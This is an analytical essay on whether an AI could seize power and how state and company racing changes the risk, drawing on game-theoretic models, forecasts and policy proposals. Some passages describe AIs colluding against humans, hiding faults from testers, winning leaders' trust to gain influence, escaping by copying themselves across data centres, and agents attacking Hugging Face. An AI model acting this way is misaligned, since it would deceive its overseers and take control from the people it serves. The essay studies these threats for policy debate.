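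Their calculation uses rough data, and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode. Shortages could also weaken the loop later, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments and models may need data that is hard to collect. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, and think an acceleration is more likely to begin in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in fields where answers are harder to check. An AI that improved this way might become much better at hacking without getting much better at predicting what a general will do.

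Experts were divided even before these estimates. In the 2023 survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median AI researcher gave about an even chance that a particular argument was broadly correct, much as in 2016. The argument was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 METR study in which the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 8%.

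### Factories and nuclear weapons

Fearon imagines an AGI that has worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to build the factories and train an army to use the drones, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things the AGI doesn't. Coordinating all this would slow a government down, and it would slow an AI down even more if the AI had to hide what the factories were for.

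Fearon mainly asks whether AGI would let one country disarm another that has nuclear weapons, and he thinks it would not. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at nearly the same time, without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose its movements by tossing coins. If AGI produced a perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. Nuclear weapons already keep North Korea fairly safe from invasion, despite its tiny economy.

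He complains that people who debate these questions often assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If we can assume it has any power we like, no defence will be good enough. This is a fair criticism of the Sable story, in which the AI's abilities increase whenever the plot requires it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They are right, but we can't estimate how likely a threat is if we can't describe it, so their reply shows only that we shouldn't be complacent.

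Fearon's argument applies best to an attacker with a country of its own to lose. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. Nuclear missiles would be of little use against an AI whose copies run in data centres all over the world, including some in the defender's own cities. An AI might also try to influence the people who control the missiles instead of attacking the missiles. Fearon accepts that deterrence could fail if AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers mind control on that scale fanciful. In AI 2027, Agent-5 doesn't need mind control, because the leaders come to trust it over months of good advice. Nuclear weapons would make it very hard for an AI to conquer a great power by force, but they would do little to stop one from gaining influence inside its government.

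### Whether other AIs would stop it

A rogue AI would probably not be the only advanced AI in the world. Companies and governments would have others, perhaps just as capable, which could look for its copies, repair the systems it attacked and check its claims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people could use powerful systems safely by having them check one another. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services that do limited tasks. If many AIs with different training and tasks review the same plan, a dangerous plan gets through only if every reviewer that could expose it keeps quiet. People can make that less likely by limiting communication between AIs and rewarding any that report a problem.

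Yudkowsky rejected schemes of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks sufficiently intelligent AIs could predict one another's behaviour by examining one another's code, make bargains that people couldn't join, and act as if they were one agent. If people stood in the way of what several AIs each wanted, the AIs could remove the people and divide what was left.

This summer's events give some support to both Drexler and Yudkowsky. Nearly all the agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack on Hugging Face, but most of them were copies of one model, so Drexler's condition that the AIs should differ did not hold. OpenAI also had not set any of them to watch the others. Yudkowsky predicts that different AIs will make binding agreements by reading each other's code. Nobody has seen this happen, and today's models are too large and too poorly understood for anyone to read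 them that way.

Rival AIs are therefore a safeguard as long as most of them do what their owners want. That safeguard is weak if every company makes the same mistakes in training, since misaligned AIs from different companies might all prefer less human supervision. A balance of power among AIs also doesn't necessarily protect humans, just as European powers checked one another for much of the nineteenth century while dividing up other continents.

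### Putting a probability on it

The best-known attempt to combine the steps is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
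|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do very great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5% |
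| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His fifth premise bears most directly on whether an AI could prevail. He thought people would more likely than not regain control, even after AI had done roughly a trillion dollars of damage. Open Philanthropy asked several reviewers for their own overall estimates. Thorstad's was 0.00002%, Kokotajlo's was 65% and Soares's was at least 77%.

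Yudkowsky calls one danger of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. You can make almost any event look unlikely by breaking it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has passed five stages has shown that he is much stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above half. Similarly, if AI had already escaped control and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, we would have learned something about how capable it was and how badly people were responding.

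*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts instead from four ways that people might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, governments might ban the research that would make it so, powerful AI might not want to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any that did. Humanity dies out only if all four fail. If the chance of failure is 50% at each stage, the probability of extinction is about 6%. If it is 90%, the probability is about 66%. Neither method is neutral, because listing steps to disaster tends to produce a low probability of disaster, while listing ways to escape can produce a high one.

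Survey respondents can estimate the overall risk directly instead of multiplying probabilities, but they still disagree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged, even though participants had months to argue and could win money for being persuasive.

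Individual estimates differ even more, partly because people are estimating different things. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that no AI was trying to cause. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below that of an asteroid wiping us out. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated the outcomes separately, giving a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI being built.

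## How racing between states and companies changes the risk

Such estimates depend partly on how the people building AI behave. A developer with time to spare can test a system and start again if it finds a fault, but one that expects a rival to overtake it next month may skip the test. Researchers have mostly used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when developers would take that risk. Their models are simple, and modest changes in the assumptions can change the recommendation from racing to stopping.

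### Two states and a shared danger

Suppose that each of two states can either build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If the first state to build it keeps control, that state gets 100 and the other gets −100. If either state loses control, both get −1000. If both race, they are equally likely to come first. The chance of losing control is *r* if one state builds alone and *q* if both race, and *q* is higher than *r* because competition makes each side hurry.

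If *r* is 5%, a state that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45, while the state that stopped can expect −0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = −145. If both race, each is as likely to get 100 as −100, so those payoffs cancel out and only the risk of losing 1000 remains. With *q* at 8%, each can expect −0.08 × 1000 = −80.

| What one state can expect | *r* 5%, *q* 8% | *r* 20%, *q* 25% | *r* 20%, *q* 35% |
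|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other stops | 45 | −120 | −120 |
| It stops, the other races | −145 | −280 | −280 |
| Both race | −80 | −250 | −350 |

At 5% and 8%, racing is the better choice for each state whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and each has an expected payoff of −80, although each would get 0 if neither raced. Salib and Goldstein identified the same prisoner's dilemma between people and an AI, but here both sides are human.

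At 20% and 25%, each state does best to stop if its rival stops, but loses less by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*, or a coordination game. With these numbers, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to stop too.

At 20% and 35%, a state does better to stop, even if that lets a racing rival win, because a second racer would add too much danger.

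Two thresholds produce these results. A state gains by racing alone only if *r* is below about 9%. It gains by joining the other's race only if *q* is below 10% plus nine-tenths of *r*. When *r* is 20%, that limit is 28%, so a state gains by joining if *q* is 25% but not if *q* is 35%. If *r* were 5% and *q* were 20%, each state would want to race if the other stopped and to stop if the other raced. This is the game of chicken, in which each side benefits from convincing the other that it won't stop.

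The thresholds depend on the payoffs, which leaders could reasonably set differently. A company might count only a tenth of the damage if most of it would fall on other people, and it would then race in all three cases. The example also leaves out any benefit both sides would share from AI that stayed under control, and it assumes that the two states agree about the danger. Experts' estimates of the overall risk differ enormously, so one government might think it was in a prisoner's dilemma while the other thought racing was irrational.

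### More racers and better information

In practice, a developer can be more or less careful and has more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its caution, builds the first AI. The winner's caution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

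Armstrong and colleagues looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, they all choose a caution of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, where *μ* is the highest possible skill, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, but with five teams the risk is 60%. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so the harm it might do by winning recklessly matters less to its decision. Halving the enmity reduces the five-team risk to 20%.

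More surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk. If each of the two teams learns how skilled it is, the risk rises from zero to 33%, and if they also learn each other's skill, it reaches 42%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to be less careful. A leader that knows the runner-up is close also becomes less cautious, until the runner-up no longer thinks overtaking is worth the danger. But teams that mildly dislike each other can be safer if they share what they know, and adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own.

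In every version, the most skilled team wins, as it would if no team cut corners, so cutting corners changes only the chance of disaster.

The result about information points to a drawback of having the United States and China inspect each other's laboratories. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement will probably also learn how far ahead it is. That does little harm if the agreement holds, but if it collapses, both sides will go back to racing with a much better idea of how close the race is. The model is optimistic in assuming that a team taking every precaution runs no risk.

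### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, modelled the choice facing two countries more directly in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to get there first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents the risks of misuse, uncontrolled AGI and war between great powers.

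Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss from acceleration is below 16, and in a coordination game if it is above 16.

In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however high the cost, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The second country to accelerate therefore adds no danger. In the worked example, this assumption means setting *q* equal to *r*. They list it among their limitations, and it is a serious one because it excludes any case in which a country's best response to a racing rival is to stop.

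They also tried a longer version in which AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can then deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, since both sides have many years of ordinary profits to protect. If both come to believe that AGI is a year away, they have little ordinary profit left to protect, and the threat weakens. A forecast that AGI is imminent could therefore make racing more attractive even if it is wrong. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models dangers such as misuse and misalignment as accumulating over time, and finds that this could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

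Some critics of racing argue against it using its supporters' own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that a system able to defeat every army on Earth would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. They add that it could give such an advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which is when its makers would have the least time to learn to control it. This is the best part of their argument, because the people who expect the most from superintelligence have the greatest need to explain how they would control it.

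Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (The table makes sense only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But the threshold is that low because they value mutual restraint ten times as highly as mutual racing.

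Trust is also harder if, as they assume, a government regards being at an enemy's mercy as just as bad as human extinction. In one illustration, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, so it goes ahead. If second place in the worked example also counted as a loss of 1000, stopping would no longer always be better at 20% and 35%. Each state would do best to match the other, and would stop only if it were about 75% sure that its rival would too.

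*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these papers, argues that a ban could serve both states' interests. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe and a state that pauses has none, and it varies how bad a catastrophe would be. If the two states are level, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas imply that both will race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony". Between these limits, each state does what the other does. When luck plays a larger part, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

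A fourth outcome is possible when one state is well ahead. The leader may pause because it has little need to hurry, while the trailing state races because it has no other way to win. Opponents of a ban fear this outcome most.

Under the paper's "moratorium", however, a state that pauses can still win, and somebody always builds superintelligence in the end, so it is not quite a ban. A state is really choosing between building superintelligence recklessly and building it with perfect care, and would find it much easier to choose care than to give it up altogether. Roussel and colleagues admit that competition still dominates, but think leaders are becoming more worried about losing control. They rely mostly on open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its rival was about to win. The paper has not been peer reviewed,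 and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.

### The missing player

In all of these models, teams or states make the choices, and the AI appears only as a probability of disaster or an amount of damage. The −1000 in the worked example would be the same whether a rogue AI seized power, terrorists used an AI to make a pathogen, or a bug shut down the world's power stations. The case against racing therefore doesn't depend on treating AI as a competitor, and someone who agrees with Lindsay that no machine can have anything at stake could accept all of the mathematics. The models also can't be evidence that an AI might win, because the AI isn't a player in them.

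In Goldstein's model of war, an AI can bargain and fight, but all of humanity is a single opposing party. A model with two rival states and an AI that could deal with either would be closer to the story in AI 2027.

Making the AI a player could change the results, mainly because the risk would no longer be a fixed number that both governments could try to estimate. An AI with plans of its own would have a reason to hide its faults during testing. Two governments might then race because they believed the risks were 5% and 8%, when the true figures were 20% and 35%. Each would expect −80, but the correct figure would be −350. Extra caution might also improve safety less than Armstrong and colleagues assume, if the AI learned to pass its makers' tests. And an AI that benefited from the race might encourage it, as the two AIs in AI 2027 do by alarming their governments.

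An AI could also weaken the race by accident. If one were caught trying to escape, both governments might decide that the danger was much greater than they had thought, and prefer to stop racing.

### What happens when people play the race out

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing exercise that Perrigo described, lets people make these choices themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. Four teams play, two as states and two as technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies on a map that the designers drew in advance. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and they may keep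 some moves secret.

In the games, races usually ended badly. Companies tended to side with their own governments and told them how much they cared about safety, while often neglecting it internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. When one team was clearly about to win, the losing side frequently used military force to stop it. Theft of AI models was among the most common events. Agreements to slow down were possible, usually when a government imposed them on its companies, but teams had little trust in one another and often deceived each other. Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate.

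Over the years, the organizers became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to think it was critical to a good outcome that each side promise to let the other keep its system of government. In the worked example, such a promise would make second place less terrible, which would give both sides less reason to race.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. The game exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules include ways for everyone to lose. A facilitator decides on the spot whether a military strike succeeds and how safe an advanced AI turns out to be, so here too the AI is treated as an event rather than a player. The study relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games.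 Many players worked in AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

The exercise is useful for finding moves that a simple model omits, such as a company reassuring its government while cutting its safety team, but it can't show how often they would happen. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless cite the games to support their claim that a losing state might attack. This support is weak because the players knew they faced no real retaliation.

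### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner, who once worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wants America to build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that the most dangerous period will come when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A country only two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped to fix a problem during that period, but one that was a year or two ahead could stop and still finish first. He wants laboratories to guard their secrets much better so that rivals cannot catch up by stealing them. He thinks that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

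The model in "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports Aschenbrenner. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's caution rises in direct proportion to its lead. But if two teams speed up by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. His plan would therefore work only if America sped up more than China did.

Restraint by one side may also achieve little. If the risk is 8% when both the United States and China race and 5% when only China does, an American withdrawal leaves Americans with most of the danger as well as a dominant rival. If Chinese developers were more careless than American ones, withdrawing could even increase the risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the same reasoning to companies, whose rivals may be DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as easily as China. A company that thinks it is more responsible than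 its competitors can always use that belief to justify staying in front.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing undermines the safety work a lead is supposed to make possible. Much of that work is testing whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use if the developer won't stop after a bad result for fear of losing the race. If development runs twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

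Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most about safety from the most advanced systems, and that AI may soon do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But solving alignment would address only one of the five dangers they list. The others are deliberate misuse, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to obedient machines. Addressing those takes laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which depend on political deliberation that faster computers don't speed up.

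They also doubt that the winner would dominate. The first country to reach a given level of AI may have little advantage over a rival one level behind, though it could easily defeat one fifteen levels behind. A large lead gives rivals a reason to steal the technology, and AI companies are poorly protected against a major power's spies. If theft fails, the rival may turn to sabotage or missiles. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might tolerate an American project if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

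These are good reasons to doubt that a long, safe lead is available, but they don't show that a country should stop if its rival certainly won't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing to account for the extra danger, yet their payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They say they are uncertain what a state should do if it knew its rival would race, and their case depends on the claim that each side can influence the other. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on influencing China, though he would do so from a position of strength.

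In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. This includes preparing to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons. A country that can survive coming second has less to fear from losing to a human rival, but losing control of an AI would be as harmful as before.

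### Stopping a rival by force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could prevent each other from finishing the race, a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that saw its rival making a bid for dominance could sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Data centres are big and easy to damage, so each side could stop the other and neither would gain by trying to pull ahead. They warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke this kind of response, though Wang had published an advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War" weeks before the paper appeared.

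In the worked example, a state that races alone at a risk of 5% can expect a payoff of 45. If sabotage would leave it with −50 instead, it would do better to stop if it thought the chance of sabotage was above about 47%. A credible threat of sabotage could therefore resolve the prisoner's dilemma without requiring trust, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that carefully designed deterrence may be one alternative to racing.

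A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project has to happen before the project succeeds. A government would have to decide when the rival was too close to AGI, using secret and incomplete evidence about software. Satellite images might show nothing if the decisive progress came from better algorithms in data centres that looked the same as before. The government might start the war it wanted to avoid by striking too early, or might wait so long that the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

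### Whether China is racing

All of this matters less if only one country is racing. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is very little evidence that China's government has entered a race to superintelligence. Chinese policy has mostly focused on using AI in the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but none for reaching AGI. Abraham and colleagues also note signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in mid-2025, thought that no race to AGI had started yet.

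Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his aim is AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. They say the American Enterprise Institute, which opposes a ban on superintelligence, pointed to his announcement. A company's roadmap isn't a national policy, and technology executives often promise more than they intend to build. But the American race also began with companies, and the government adopted it later.

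The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of what Beijing has publicly set out to do. It is weaker on how Beijing would react if it believed Washington was close to a decisive advantage, and the models depend on that reaction. People can also race against a rival who has dropped out. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany wasn't close to building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

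An American pause would test whether China is racing, but the result would depend on what is holding Chinese developers back. A pause would slow them down too if they rely on copying American advances, but it would give them time to catch up if their main problem is a shortage of chips.

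## How people who fear extinction use the claim

A common reply to proposals for a pause is that China will build AGI anyway. That reply assumes that AGI is coming whatever Americans do, that whoever builds it first will control it, and that American control would be better than Chinese control. People who fear extinction usually attack the second assumption. They argue that if the builder can't control the AI, an American superintelligence would be about as bad for Americans as a Chinese one, and the US would gain nothing by building it first.

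Two governments that would lose to the same AI share an interest in avoiding that loss, so the question shifts from which of them is ahead to whether either should build it. The Cold War is a partial precedent. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty that scrapped a whole class of missiles. But each side kept thousands of warheads. Both had also known for forty years what nuclear weapons did, whereas nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does.

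The claim doesn't refute the assumption that AGI is coming regardless, so it is a much better argument for an agreement that stops every developer than for one country stopping alone. It also weakens as the estimated danger falls.

Some people have taken the same fear as a reason to race harder. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes one response to the prospect of a machine that will seize the world, which is to build another that seizes it sooner without destroying it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic partly because they worried about OpenAI. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, suggested that people should at least consider preventing anyone from building a machine that would seize the world.

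### What each of them asks for

Grace's best-known version of the argument, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, appeared in TIME in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, two sides may spend a fortune on weapons and end up where they began, but neither dares to stop because the other could pull ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the worse choice even for a selfish player. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob.

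Grace asks for less than others who use the claim. She wants caution, talks between rivals, commitments that others can check, and regulation. She also says the right choice depends on several things nobody has measured, such as how much a slower pace would improve safety and how bad it would be to come second. She adds that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors who decide the pace may care a great deal.

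Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers the objection that the companies are plainly racing by distinguishing what people are doing from what would benefit them. In her analogy, chess champions may play chess all day, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. She now pictures several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents.

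Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, is much blunter. In October 2024 he published *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against what its supporters call the "entente" strategy, which Amodei had endorsed a few days earlier. The strategy calls for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and use the lead to gain military superiority and win over other countries. Tegmark called it a delusion, arguing that a lead is useful only to someone who can control what they have built.

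The next month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, answered that an AGI race is "a suicide race". He argued that competitors would have no time to work out how to control AGI and every incentive to hand decisions to it. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, for science, medicine, industry and defence. He promises that this would strengthen American leadership for generations, so countries would still compete, but over Tool AI.

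Critics of Tool AI say a helpful tool could write the code for something dangerous. Tegmark replies that sensible safety standards would ban unrestricted assistants too, and that he counts a system as a tool only if its makers can show they can control it. This makes Tool AI safe by definition, but its makers would still have to solve much of the original problem of controlling AI.

Anthony Aguirre, another physicist who helped found the institute, wants governments to rule out AGI and superintelligence for now. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run an AI, and strict liability for companies whose systems combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. In *Control Inversion*, from the same year, he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their owners. He compares the owner to a chief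 executive who thinks far more slowly than his staff. Even if they are loyal, they have to make hundreds of decisions in the time he takes to understand one.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, want a worldwide treaty to stop that work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nobody should treat the matter as a conflict between nations, since "we all live or die as one". In their book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Researchers at their institute published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be banned. That limit is roughly a twentieth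 of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4.

These proposals become more drastic as their supporters become more certain. Someone who thinks an AI might win can reasonably ask for talks and inspections. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a catastrophic war, so it makes sense only to someone who is nearly sure that an AI would otherwise win.

### A rival, or nobody in control

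Grace's two images describe different dangers. The soldiers in the Trojan horse are opponents with a plan, while people who fall through thin ice have not lost to anyone. Many campaigners move between the two without saying so. Tegmark warns that people will cede power to AI, which could happen even if the AI had no goals, and a few lines later quotes Hinton's prediction that smarter machines "will take control". Aguirre's slow executive is somewhere in between, because he would lose control even of staff who meant well. The headline of the Bangor Daily News opinion article *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026) does not mention a rival.

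The version without a rival is much easier to defend, because it needs no claims about an AI's aims or its ability to win. Even a sceptic such as Lindsay could accept it and sign the same treaty.

Calling AI a rival is attractive because a common enemy might unite the other parties. Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. But governments also arm themselves against enemies, or try to make separate deals with them. A president who believed a hostile AI was coming might want a friendly one first. Comparing AI to a hazard such as thin ice avoids this problem, because governments can't arm themselves against a hazard.

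Real shared dangers have a mixed record of bringing rivals together. The United States and China spent much of the Covid pandemic blaming each other. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) cites a Chatham House paper which argues that global coordination on AI will take a major crisis. He considers even that too optimistic. He is more than 90% sure that some AI disaster will happen, but fears that one on the scale of Hiroshima would still not bring people together enough.

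### Amodei's two fears

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. That week, Löpfe (2026), in *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst*, asked Swiss readers in a headline whether AI would be the third superpower. The phrase ranks AI with the United States and China, which is premature because today's AI runs on hardware that people own, much of it in those two countries.

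In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

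Amodei uses pacing to mean slowing down, not stopping. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. They can from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wants America to stay ahead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he says a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and, even if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily. Democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

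On that view, a country with a six-month lead can spend six months on extra safety work, but only once. To get the year or two that Amodei hopes for, it needs either a bigger lead or China's agreement, and he asks for both. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. This is recognizably the entente strategy that Tegmark attacked in 2024, with a slower pace added. Anthropic takes the same position in a policy paper about where the two countries might stand in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage.

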